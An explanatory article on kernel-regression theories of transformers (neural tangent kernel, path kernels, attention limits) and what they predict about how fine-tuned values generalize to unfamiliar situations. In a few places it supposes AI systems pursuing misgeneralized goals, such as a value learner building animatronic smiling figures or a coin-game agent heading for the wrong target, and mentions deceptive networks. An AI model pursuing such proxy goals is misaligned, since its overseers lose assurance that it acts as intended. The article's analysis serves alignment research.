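# What kernel-regression views of transformers imply for value learning and alignment generalization

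## Kernel regression, transformers and value learning: the background

Kernel regression is a family of statistical methods that predict the value of a new case by comparing it with cases whose values are already known. The more similar a known case is to the new one, the more it counts toward the prediction, and the function that measures similarity is called the kernel. A kernel method keeps its examples and uses them for every prediction. Transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models, instead keep billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and no examples. But since 2018 theorists have proved that very large neural networks trained in the usual way behave like kernel regression under certain conditions, and other researchers have found something similar in how language models use examples in a prompt.

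AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers show a model how to behave in a limited set of situations and then release it into many others, so they need to know how it will behave there. In the well-developed theory of kernel methods, a model's behavior in a new situation depends on that situation's similarity to the training cases, which can be calculated. How much of this theory applies to transformers depends on which kernel method the transformer resembles and which examples are included in the comparison.

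### Kernels, smoothers and ridge regression

A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that takes two inputs and returns a number measuring how similar the learner treats them as being. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which for inputs on a line is exp(−(x − x′)²/2σ²). It equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart, and the bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues, 2025) also lists kernels for non-numeric inputs, such as strings of text, molecules and networks.

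Most of the theory also requires a kernel to be symmetric and positive definite. Positive definite means that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real coefficients c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of all the terms cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. Any such kernel is an inner product between two feature vectors, which are lists of numbers, possibly infinitely long, that describe the two inputs. Choosing a kernel therefore amounts to choosing features, and a learner with a fixed kernel has a fixed set of features.

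The simplest way to predict with a kernel is to take a weighted average of the known labels. Nadaraya and Watson proposed this independently in 1964, and the result is the kernel smoother:

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) / Σⱼ k(x, xⱼ)

Here x₁, …, xₙ are the training inputs and y₁, …, yₙ their labels. If the kernel is never negative, neither are the weights, and dividing by their total makes them sum to one, so every prediction stays within the range of the labels. As the bandwidth σ shrinks, the prediction approaches the label of the nearest training point, and as σ grows, it approaches the average of all the labels at every input. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with 40 noisy points from a known curve. A bandwidth of 0.1 fits the noise, 2.0 flattens the curve, and 0.5 follows it closely except near the ends.

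Kernel ridge regression fits a function instead of taking an average. It looks for the f that minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²

where the first term is the error on the training labels and the second is a penalty on the size of f, a quantity that grows as f becomes less smooth. The best function always has the form Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), a weighted sum of similarities to the training points, and its prediction at x is

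f(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + nλI)⁻¹ y

In this formula, k(x) is the list of similarities between x and the training points, y is the list of labels, I is the identity matrix, and K is the table of similarities among the training points. The smoother has no counterpart to K, so it compares the new case with each training case separately. Ridge regression also accounts for similarities among the training cases, so two near-duplicates do not count as two independent pieces of evidence. Its effective weights on the labels can be negative and need not sum to one. Letting λ shrink to zero gives ridgeless regression, which yields the smallest-norm function that fits every label exactly, when the kernel allows an exact fit.

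The literature uses "kernel regression" for both methods. Kanagawa and colleagues warn readers not to confuse positive definite kernels with the smoothing kernels of nonparametric statistics, which need not be positive definite.

Kernel ridge regression also has a probabilistic interpretation. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution, with the kernel giving the covariance between the values at two inputs. If the prior is a Gaussian process with mean zero and the training labels have independent Gaussian noise of variance s², the posterior mean at x is k(x)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y, which is the ridge formula with nλ = s². The kernel therefore expresses a prior belief about which cases have related values, and the penalty reflects the expected label noise. The posterior variance measures how much uncertainty remains at a given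 point after observing the data. If the prior mean is some function m(x) instead of zero, the data correct m near the training points and leave it largely unchanged far from them.

### A worked example with three judgments

Suppose situations are points on a line and a learner has human verdicts on three of them: approval (+1) at x = 0 and x = 1, and disapproval (−1) at x = 3. The learner must predict the verdict at x = 2 using a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1, exp(−(x − x′)²/2).

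That point has similarity exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 to the approval at 0, and exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 to both the approval at 1 and the disapproval at 3. In the smoother, the labels at 1 and 3 cancel, so the approval at 0 makes the prediction positive. Its value is 0.135/1.35, or about +0.10.

Ridgeless regression also needs the similarities among the training points, which are 0.607 between 0 and 1, 0.135 between 1 and 3, and 0.011 between 0 and 3. Requiring the function to hit all three labels gives three equations for the coefficients:

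a₀ + 0.607a₁ + 0.011a₃ = 1

0.607a₀ + a₁ + 0.135a₃ = 1

0.011a₀ + 0.135a₁ + a₃ = −1

The solution is a₀ ≈ 0.50, a₁ ≈ 0.85 and a₃ ≈ −1.12. The disapproval has the largest coefficient in magnitude because it is far from the other examples, while the two approvals are close together and each contributes more to the prediction at the other. At x = 2 the prediction is 0.135 × 0.50 + 0.607 × 0.85 − 0.607 × 1.12, or about −0.10, which reverses the earlier verdict even though the data and kernel are the same.

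That prediction is a weighted sum of the three labels, with weights of −0.310 for the label at 0, 0.726 for the one at 1 and 0.512 for the one at 3. The weight at 0 is negative, so approval there lowers the prediction at 2. If the score at 0 were lower, the curve would be climbing as it passed 1, and a smooth curve that is still climbing at 1 is higher at 2. The prediction also depends on the penalty. It is −0.015 with nλ = 1 and +0.004 with nλ = 2, which is approval again.

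The disagreement is larger far from the data. At x = 10 the nearest training point is the disapproval at 3, and its similarity is exp(−24.5), or roughly 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The smoother divides by the total similarity, so only relative similarities matter. The point at 3 is about nine million times as similar as the next nearest, so the smoother predicts −1 to within a millionth. Ridgeless regression does not divide by the total. It multiplies the coefficient −1.12 by 2 × 10⁻¹¹ and predicts almost exactly zero.

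The kernel k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′ gives yet another answer. Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty then amounts to fitting a straight line by least squares, and the line keeps falling.

| Rule | Prediction at x = 2 | Prediction at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Smoother, Gaussian kernel | +0.10 | −1.00 |
| Ridgeless regression, Gaussian kernel | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Ridgeless regression, kernel 1 + xx′ | −0.14 | −5.86 |

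The disagreement at x = 2 is arguably not very serious. On the Gaussian-process reading, the posterior standard deviation there is about 0.54, so −0.10 is hardly distinguishable from zero. At x = 10 the standard deviation is 1, the same as before any data, and the prediction of zero means that the three judgments carry no information about that case. The smoother's −1 comes with no measure of uncertainty. So knowing that a system generalizes "like a kernel method" is not enough to determine what happens to a value far from the data. The value may persist at full strength, fade to its prior level, or grow without limit, depending on both the rule and the kernel.

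### Transformers and how developers train them

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. A transformer turns each token into a vector, adds information about its position, and passes the sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part and a small feed-forward network. In the attention part, learned matrices give every position a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The layer scores the query at one position against the keys at that position and earlier ones, converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and uses them to average the corresponding values. Attention therefore has the form of a kernel smoother over the text in the prompt. Each layer has several attention heads, which compute such averages in parallel. The feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately.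 The last layer's output vector at a position determines the probabilities for the token that follows.

The network has to learn the similarity it uses in this averaging. Dive into Deep Learning explains that interpreting a verb may require finding its subject several tokens back, and no fixed distance between inputs captures that relation, so the network learns the spaces in which it compares queries with keys.

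Training adjusts the model's parameters by gradient descent, which repeatedly computes how a small change in each parameter would change the error, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training happens in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token over an enormous body of text. Some developers follow this with a stage called midtraining. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as conversations in which an assistant behaves well. Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of example answers. In the standard version, people or another model judge which of two responses is better, a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

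A model's parameters are fixed once training ends, but it can still learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. This ability is called in-context learning.

Shalizi (2023), in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model does not keep its training data, and that its parameters take up far less memory than the training text would. The model therefore cannot literally search that text for contexts like the present one and see which words followed them, which is the naive picture he starts from. This matters for any comparison with kernel methods, because if a transformer compares new cases with its training data, it must do so implicitly, through what its parameters retain from training. By contrast, its attention layers can directly compare the examples in a prompt.

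### Value learning and alignment generalization

Value learning means having a system learn human values or preferences from examples, judgments or feedback instead of writing them down as rules. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues for this approach by analogy with vision, where people can train a system to recognize a cat in a video even though nobody can write a formal criterion for doing so. In his proposal, the training data are outcomes labeled with how good they are.

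Labels on some outcomes are consistent with many different values. Soares retells a parable about a classifier trained to find tanks hidden in woods. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the classifier learned to tell bright pictures from dark. He then imagines a value learner trained on data in which happy people are rated highly and suffering people poorly. The learner could fit these data by valuing human-shaped objects that proclaim happiness, and go on to build animatronic ones. As a safeguard, he proposes a learner that identifies which dimensions its data leave open and asks its operators about them, but he presents this as an unsolved problem. A Gaussian process partly provides this safeguard, because its posterior variance rises as cases become less familiar. But the variance rises only along dimensions that affect the kernel.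 If the kernel's value doesn't depend on whether a smiling figure has a brain, the animatronic counts as a familiar case and the variance stays low.

Alignment generalization is the extent to which values trained in some situations govern behaviour in new ones. Researchers can now measure this in language models, and early results are mixed. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded an OpenAI model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The trained model beat a comparison model trained with equal computing power on 44 of 53 benchmarks, and training on health conversations alone improved conduct in other fields. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports that training on stories about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems shifted answers to questions close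 to those stories but made no consistent difference in more realistic chat and agent tests.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come closest to isolating what a kernel account would have to explain. They trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently, one by affordability and the other by attachment to America, then fine-tuned both copies on identical data about those preferences. In unrelated areas, the first copy then favoured affordable things and the second endorsed pro-American positions. Because the fine-tuning examples and labels were the same, the difference must come from the earlier training, which could have changed the model's measure of similarity, the starting point for its predictions, or both.

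Alignment researchers took an interest in kernels because of this kind of ambiguity. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022), an explanatory post from a training programme for alignment researchers, gives the example of an agent trained to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. If the coin is then moved, the training data don't determine whether the agent will head for the coin or for the end of the level. That depends on the learner's built-in biases, which a kernel would describe exactly. For example, one could use the kernel to check whether a picture of a lion in the snow counts as closer to one of a husky in the snow or one of a lion in the grass. The post describes the payoff so far as modest. The mathematics expresses a network's biases as a ranking of wave-like functions, and nobody knows how to translate a question such as whether a network is deceptive into those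 terms.

### Three claims that share a name

People who call transformers kernel machines may mean any of three things, depending on which examples they think the model compares a new case with.

The broadest kernel view concerns training as a whole. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proves that for any model trained by gradient descent in sufficiently small steps, the output for an input x equals Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ) + b. The sum runs over all the training data, b is the output of the untrained model, and K measures how similarly the model's outputs at x and xᵢ respond to changes in the parameters, added up over the course of training. (The neural tangent kernel is this measure at a single moment.) The theorem is weaker than the title suggests because the coefficients aᵢ depend on x, as Domingos notes in a remark, whereas in an ordinary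 kernel machine they are the same for every input. The kernel also depends on the path that training took, so it cannot be written down beforehand. The formula therefore divides a finished prediction among the training examples but does not forecast it.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) make a narrower claim about fine-tuning in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They ask why adjusting a hundred million or more parameters on a couple of dozen examples does not lead to overfitting. They propose that fine-tuning can amount to kernel regression on those examples, with a kernel that comes from the pretrained network. This happens if each step changes the output almost exactly in proportion to the change in the parameters, and if the gradients that define the features stay about the same as before fine-tuning. The claim is compatible with pretraining having been nothing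 like kernel regression, since the useful features may have come from pretraining.

The remaining claim concerns the prompt rather than training. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that a language model given worked examples answers a new question by averaging the examples' labels, giving more weight to examples whose inputs it represents internally as similar to the new question. Their formula is the smoother, not ridge regression. The average covers only the few examples in the prompt, and those examples don't affect the model's answers to other prompts.

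Each of these claims needs its own evidence, and they have different consequences for value learning. If the claim about fine-tuning holds, a developer's value data act as a correction to the pretrained model. With a kernel that decays with distance, as in the three-point example, that correction fades in unfamiliar situations, and the model behaves much as it did before fine-tuning. If the claim about prompts holds, a model shown a few approved and disapproved cases will apply the verdict from the nearest one to a new case that resembles none of them, much as the smoother returned −1 at x = 10. The claim about training as a whole implies no such limit on how values generalize, because the kernel can change during training.

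## How gradient training turns into kernel regression

A training step on one example changes a network's output on every other input, because all the outputs depend on the same parameters. Tracking these side effects leads to kernel regression. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) derives this result for networks with infinitely wide layers. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a simpler derivation and bounds the error at finite width.

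### From parameter updates to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output on input x when its parameters are θ, and let θ₀ be the parameters at the start of training. As long as θ stays close to θ₀,

f(x; θ) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here f₀(x) is the starting output and ∇f(x) is the gradient at θ₀, which lists how fast the output at x changes with each parameter. The approximation is linear in the parameters, though usually not in x, so it treats the network as a linear model with one fixed feature per parameter.

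Suppose training minimizes the squared error ½ Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² in steps so small that the parameters move continuously, an idealization known as gradient flow. The parameters then follow

dθ/dt = −Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)

The output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the line above gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

This K is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the parameter changes that raise the output at x also raise it at x′. If the output at a training input is too low, training on that input raises it and changes the output at every other input in proportion to K, lowering it where K is negative. For a finite network, the same inner product is called the empirical NTK.

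A straight line a + bx is the simplest case. Its gradient with respect to a and b is (1, x), so its tangent kernel is 1 + xx′. The example with three judgments used this kernel, and its predictions kept falling.

To find the trained predictor, first look at the training inputs X alone. Their errors r = f(X) − y obey dr/dt = −K(X,X) r, so r shrinks as exp(−K(X,X)t). Putting this back into the equation for df(x)/dt and adding up the changes gives the output at time t:

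fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−K(X,X)t)) (y − f₀(X))

The formula requires K(X,X) to be invertible, which takes at least as many parameters as training examples. After long training the exponential vanishes, leaving

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

The trained model is the starting model plus a ridgeless regression on the starting model's errors. The starting output f₀ plays the role of the prior mean m(x) of a Gaussian process. Suppose the model in the three-judgment example has the Gaussian kernel and starts with an output of +0.5 everywhere. After training, it predicts −0.06 at x = 2, close to the −0.10 it would have predicted starting from zero. At x = 10, far from the data, it still predicts +0.5.

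If f₀ comes from random starting weights, different runs reach predictors that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. The average prediction over runs equals the posterior mean of a Gaussian process with the NTK as its kernel. Lee and colleagues show that the spread between runs is generally not the posterior variance of any probabilistic model, though it is if training adjusts only the last layer. Disagreement between retrained copies is therefore an imperfect substitute for the posterior variance, which a value learner could use to decide when to ask its operators.

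The closed formula also depends on using squared error as the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, which falls as the probability of the correct token rises, and under that loss some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target. Lee and colleagues derived linear dynamics for cross-entropy, but found that late in training the gap between a network and its linear approximation could become much larger than with squared error.

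### Why the kernel stays fixed in wide networks

The rate equation for f(x) is exact for any differentiable network if K is computed from the current gradients, but the solution is exact only if K doesn't change during training. Jacot and colleagues studied fully connected networks, in which every unit of a layer feeds every unit of the next. They proved that as the layers get wider, the kernel at a random start converges to a fixed function that depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. They also proved that in this limit the kernel stays at that function throughout training.

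A small model shows why. Take n units, each the product of two trainable weights:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σⱼ aⱼ bⱼ x

The model's tangent kernel is xx′ times the average of aⱼ² + bⱼ² over the units. If the weights start as independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, this average is close to 2 when n is large, whatever the draw. If the model is then trained to output 1 at x = 1, starting from an output of 0 and an average of exactly 2, solving the equations for the weights gives an average of 2√(1 + f²/n) when the output reaches f. By the end of training, the kernel has grown by 41% with one unit, 0.5% with 100 units and 0.005% with 10,000. With many units, each weight needs to move only by an amount on the order of 1/√n. These small movements together raise the output from 0 to 1 but barely change any gradient.

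For networks of any depth, Lee and colleagues prove that, at every point in training, the gap between the network's output and that of its linear approximation shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as the width n grows. The theorem assumes squared error, a dataset that stays fixed as the width grows, a limiting kernel with no zero eigenvalue on the data, and a learning rate below a threshold set by the kernel. In their experiments, the gap grew with more data and shrank with more width, so a large width does not guarantee a small gap when the dataset is also large. The two outputs still agreed closely for an image network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs.

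A model can also behave this way without being wide. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) shows that almost any smooth model becomes lazy if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large constant α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α as far to reach the labels, so the gradients change little. In the small model, the kernel changes by the same 0.5% with one unit whose output is multiplied by 10 as with 100 units. More generally, by the paper's criterion, training is lazy when the initial error, multiplied by the model's curvature in its parameters and divided by the square of its slope, is much less than 1.

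Infinite width does not always make training lazy either. If the small model divides its sum by n instead of √n, its kernel grows by 41% during training at every width. Mean-field theory covers such limits, where features can change. *Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (2026) extends it to transformers with infinitely many layers and attention heads.

Jacot and colleagues note that in the standard infinite-width limit, a network with several outputs behaves like several single-output networks trained separately. If one output scored honesty and another scored harm, training the first would not affect the second, even though both use the same hidden layers.

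### Which patterns the network learns first

With a fixed kernel, the network learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. These patterns are the eigenvectors of K(X,X). Each eigenvector v has one entry per training example, and the matrix only rescales it, so K(X,X)v = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. An error proportional to v stays proportional to v during training and shrinks as exp(−λt), so a pattern with twice the eigenvalue takes half as long to learn.

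The three-judgment example has three such patterns.

| Pattern (values at 0, 1 and 3) | Eigenvalue | Time until 1% of the error remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict at 0 and 1 (0.69, 0.71, 0.17) | 1.62 | 2.8 |
| Verdict at 3, almost alone (−0.22, −0.02, 0.98) | 1.00 | 4.6 |
| Opposite verdicts at 0 and 1 (0.69, −0.71, 0.14) | 0.38 | 12.1 |

The original labels approve at both 0 and 1, so they contain little of the slowest pattern. The learner's outputs at these two inputs start at zero and reach 1.01 and 0.95 by time 2.8. If the label at 1 were disapproval, the outputs would reach only +0.69 and −0.69 by then. A learner with this kernel is slow to learn an exception that closely resembles an approved case. Stopping early would leave the exception only partly learned, much as a ridge penalty would.

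Jacot and colleagues measured the same effect on 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network 10,000 units wide. The kernel's three largest eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue was nearly constant across the images, so the network would learn the average label about 42 times as fast as the second pattern. They then trained networks of three widths on a target that differed from the starting output only by the second pattern. Wider networks followed the predicted path more closely. The narrower ones learned somewhat faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training.

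The resulting preference for large-eigenvalue patterns is called spectral bias. Researchers first noticed it in networks that learned a function's slow, smooth variations before its rapid ones. *Spectral methods* (2026) reviews this history and notes that the NTK explains this learning order only in some architectures. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves that patterns with small eigenvalues need more examples and wider networks as well as more time. *Spectral Bias Outside the Training Set for Deep Networks* (2022) shows that the order extends beyond the training inputs to the function as a whole at the beginning of training, for networks whose width grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

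The eigenvectors depend on the inputs and the network but not on the labels, so the kernel determines which distinctions will be easy to learn before anyone labels the inputs. A distinction that is easy to state can still be hard to learn. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* gives the example of parity, the rule that checks whether a string has an odd number of ones. A very short program can compute parity, but it is hard for neural networks to learn. Likewise, a network won't necessarily learn a moral rule early just because the rule can be stated briefly.

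Small eigenvalues can keep a lazy network from fitting even its training data. Chizat and colleagues trained two widened image networks on CIFAR-10, once normally and once with the output scaled up by ten million to force laziness. Test accuracy fell from 89.7% with normal training to 61.7% with lazy training for VGG-11, and from 91.0% to 56.7% for a ResNet. The lazy networks also reached only 61.0% and 55.0% accuracy on the training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to the very uneven eigenvalues of the linearized models. These results are strong evidence that the networks' usual performance doesn't come from lazy training, but they don't show that fixed features must do badly. A method using fixed random features scored 84.2% on the same task.

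### Attention heads and the infinite-width limit

The original theorems cover fully connected networks, and their proofs do not apply to attention. In a wide fully connected layer, each output sums contributions from many independent random weights, so the output is Gaussian at the start of training and the kernel is the same for every random draw of the weights. An attention head first computes a table of scores between tokens. The table's size depends on the length of the text, so it stays finite however wide the layer becomes.

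The standard scaling divides each attention score by √d, where d is the dimension of the queries and keys. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) explains that the scores then remain random as d grows. A head turns them into one set of attention weights and uses it for every coordinate of its output, so the coordinates never become independent. Suppose there are two tokens whose values are independent and have variance 1. A head that gives weight w to the first and 1 − w to the second produces an output with variance w² + (1 − w)², which lies between ½ and 1 depending on the random scores. Over many random initializations, the output is therefore a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, which is not Gaussian.

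Each head has its own random scores, and summing over many heads averages out the differences. Hron and colleagues prove that the output becomes Gaussian as the number of heads goes to infinity, and derive the corresponding NTK. Yang's 2019 alternative is to divide the scores by d instead of √d, which gives a Gaussian limit even for a single head. But all the scores then go to zero and the head just averages the tokens, unless the query and key matrices start out identical.

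With the standard scaling, the formula for the infinite-head kernel contains an average over softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights. This average has no closed form, so Hron and colleagues replaced softmax with the identity function to get a kernel they could compute. The resulting attention weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so the layer is no longer a kernel smoother over the prompt. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, their attention kernels reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 85.0% for a linear model on averaged word vectors and 97.4% for the best systems of the time.

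Real transformers have few heads compared with their width. GPT-3 has 96. *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that, with a finite number of heads and standard scaling, the output of a wide attention layer is Gaussian given the attention scores. Since the scores are random, the overall distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian. In simulations with four tokens and two heads, the measured distribution approached the predicted one as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. The prediction also held at width 256 with either one head or 256 heads.

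This affects the tangent kernel as well as the starting output, because the gradient with respect to the value matrix contains the attention weights. With few heads, the kernel therefore still depends on the random start, however wide the layer. Two such transformers with the same design and training data could begin with different measures of similarity. The proof covers one layer with random weights, so it doesn't establish whether the kernel of a realistic transformer stays fixed during training. Sakai and colleagues leave deeper transformers and the course of training as open problems.

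In *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026) calculate that a simplified attention network would need a width above 10²⁴ to reach its NTK limit on handwritten digits. But their attention runs across the whole training set instead of the tokens in a prompt, so the figure is weak evidence about language models.

What the infinite-head limit does offer is a way to calculate which patterns in text a transformer finds easy. Lavie, Gur-Ari and Ringel (2024), in *Towards Understanding Inductive Bias in Transformers*, study a one-block transformer trained with noisy gradient descent. In the limit, the fraction of a pattern that the network learns from N examples is

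λ / (λ + σ²/N)

where λ is the pattern's eigenvalue and σ² is the noise variance. Learning most of a pattern therefore takes more than about σ²/λ examples.

Their argument about eigenvalues rests on symmetry. The network initially treats all positions except the last alike, because its position vectors start out random. If reordering the tokens in those positions also leaves the data distribution unchanged, patterns that turn into one another under reordering must have equal eigenvalues. The eigenvalues sum to about 1. With 1,000 interchangeable positions, there are 999 independent ways for single positions to deviate from the average, so each can have an eigenvalue of at most about 1/999. This limit doesn't apply to patterns that don't depend on order. The transformer is therefore biased toward functions that depend on which tokens occur, and needs more examples to learn functions that depend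 on their order.

Many human judgments depend on the order of acts, such as whether someone asked before or after taking something. Under this theory, such judgments take more examples to learn than ones that depend only on which acts occurred. Lavie and colleagues find some approximate order-symmetry in a collection of Wikipedia text, which suggests that this bias could matter for real language. Their kernel is the covariance of the network's outputs at random initialization, not the NTK, but they note that the NTK has the same symmetry and expect similar results for it.

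### Domingos's path kernel

Domingos avoids all these limits by dropping the requirement that the kernel stay fixed. The starting point is the same rate equation, with Kₜ for the tangent kernel at time t and Lᵢ′ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at xᵢ. For squared error, Lᵢ′ is just the current error f(xᵢ) − yᵢ. Adding up the changes from the start of training to its end gives

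f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Lᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

This holds for any differentiable model under gradient flow, including a transformer with any number of heads. To make it look like a kernel machine, Domingos defines the path kernel P(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, then multiplies and divides each term by it:

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ(x) P(x, xᵢ), with aᵢ(x) = −∫ Lᵢ′(t) Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / P(x, xᵢ)

The coefficient aᵢ(x) is the negative of the loss derivative averaged over training, weighted at each moment by how similar x and xᵢ were. If the kernel never changes, it cancels from the numerator and denominator, so the coefficient no longer depends on x. With squared error, the whole expression then reduces to the NTK formula.

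The result extends fairly easily to other forms of gradient descent. When each step uses only a sample of the data, an example contributes only at the steps that include it. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) shows that a changing learning rate only adds a weight inside the integral. Optimizers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each parameter, require a different kernel.

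The formula cannot predict the network's output on x in advance, because it requires the gradient at x and the training errors at every moment of training. Anyone who has recorded these has already trained the network and could run it on x. The formula also holds whatever the network learns. Suppose two agents in the coin game, trained by gradient descent on the same data, learn different goals, one to reach the coin and the other to reach the end of the level. The theorem applies to both, each with its own path kernel, and gives no reason to expect one goal over the other.

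With a fixed kernel, by contrast, we can calculate how different training data would change a prediction without training again. In the three-judgment example, the label at 0 has a weight of −0.310 in the ridgeless prediction at 2, so changing that label from approval to disapproval moves the prediction from −0.10 to +0.52. With a path kernel, changing one label changes the path the parameters take during training, and with it the similarity between all the other cases. Domingos's second version of the theorem makes this dependence explicit by moving the loss derivatives into the kernel and setting every coefficient to −1, so that the labels affect the prediction only through the kernel and the training path.

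Domingos draws two conclusions about generalization that suggest different behavior away from the training data. He argues that the theorem explains why networks can fail abruptly as a new case moves away from the nearest training example, since kernel methods in many dimensions do the same. He also notes that two distant inputs can have similar gradients, as the peaks of a sine wave do, which would let a network treat them as close. Either could be true of a particular network, depending on the gradients along its training path. The kernel representation alone is therefore not enough to answer the title question of *Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022), which discusses the theorem.

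The same difficulty affects the boldest claim in Domingos's paper, that the theorem casts doubt on the idea that deep networks discover new representations of their data. Domingos argues that the features are gradients of a function chosen in advance, and that gradient descent only selects among them. The designer does choose the function, but its gradients depend on the parameters, which are set by training. If the gradients come to group inputs in a new way, the network's features have changed in the ordinary sense, and the path kernel reflects that change rather than ruling it out.

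## What a fixed kernel predicts for trained values in unfamiliar situations

With a fixed kernel, a fine-tuned model's output in a situation x is the pretrained output f₀(x) plus the correction K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)), where X is the set of situations in the fine-tuning data and y is the behaviour the developer wants in them. The only part of the correction that depends on x is K(x,X), the list of similarities between x and the training situations, so these similarities determine how much of a trained value carries over to x.

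### Fallback to pretrained behaviour

If all the similarities are zero, the correction is also zero, and the model behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. Training longer or on more examples of the same kind doesn't change this.

A pretrained language model has good and bad habits from human text, and fine-tuning leaves them in place wherever the model falls back on f₀. A developer can check for this by running the pretrained model on the same prompts. For example, the two copies of a model that learned different explanations of the same cheese preferences also disagreed about unrelated areas. If those areas had no similarity to the cheese data, the copies must already have disagreed about them before fine-tuning. If they disagreed only afterwards, the fine-tuning must have affected those areas through the kernel.

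Two prompts to the same model are unlikely to have a similarity of exactly zero, since they usually share a language and a format and pass through the same parameters. If the last layer adds a trainable bias to the output, the gradient with respect to that bias is 1 for every input, which adds 1 to the kernel for every pair of inputs. Even a small similarity shared by all pairs can have a large effect when there are many training cases.

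### Why diversity matters more than number

Suppose every situation has similarity 1 to itself and c = 0.05 to every other situation. The fine-tuning data contain n distinct situations, and in each of them training must raise the output by the same amount Δ. By symmetry, every training case gets the same coefficient a. The correction at a training case is then a(1 − c + cn), which must equal Δ, and the correction at an unrelated situation is acn. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the trained shift that reaches the unrelated situation:

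cn / (1 − c + cn)

With 100 distinct cases, the unrelated situation moves by 5/5.95, or about 84%, of the trained shift. If the 100 cases are near-copies of one situation, their pairwise similarities are all close to 1, so their coefficients add up to about Δ. The unrelated situation then moves by only cΔ, or 5% of the trained shift.

| Fine-tuning data | Share of the shift at an unrelated situation |
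|---|---|
| 1 case | 5% |
| 100 near-copies of 1 case | 5% |
| 10 distinct cases | 34% |
| 10 distinct cases with 10 near-copies of each | 34% |
| 100 distinct cases | 84% |
| 1,000 distinct cases | 98% |

Suppose the output is the log-odds of an honest answer, and the pretrained model starts at −2 in every situation, which is a 12% chance of honesty. Training raises this to +2, or 88%, on the training cases. In an unrelated situation, the chance of an honest answer rises to 80% after training on 100 distinct cases, but only to 14% after training on 100 near-copies.

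This kernel amounts to one feature that all situations share and one private feature for each situation. Ridgeless regression makes the smallest change that fits the data. With a single case, that change falls mostly on the private feature, which has a weight of 0.95, compared with 0.05 for the shared feature. Adding distinct cases shifts more of the change to the shared feature, because one change there serves them all, while each case would need its own private change. Adding near-copies of a case doesn't cause this shift, because they have the same private feature.

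A fixed kernel predicts that how widely a value spreads depends more on the diversity of the training cases than on their number. Half the shift reaches unrelated situations after 19 distinct cases if c is 0.05, but only after 999 if c is 0.001. The formula is the same for good and bad behaviour, so diverse examples of bad conduct would spread it just as widely.

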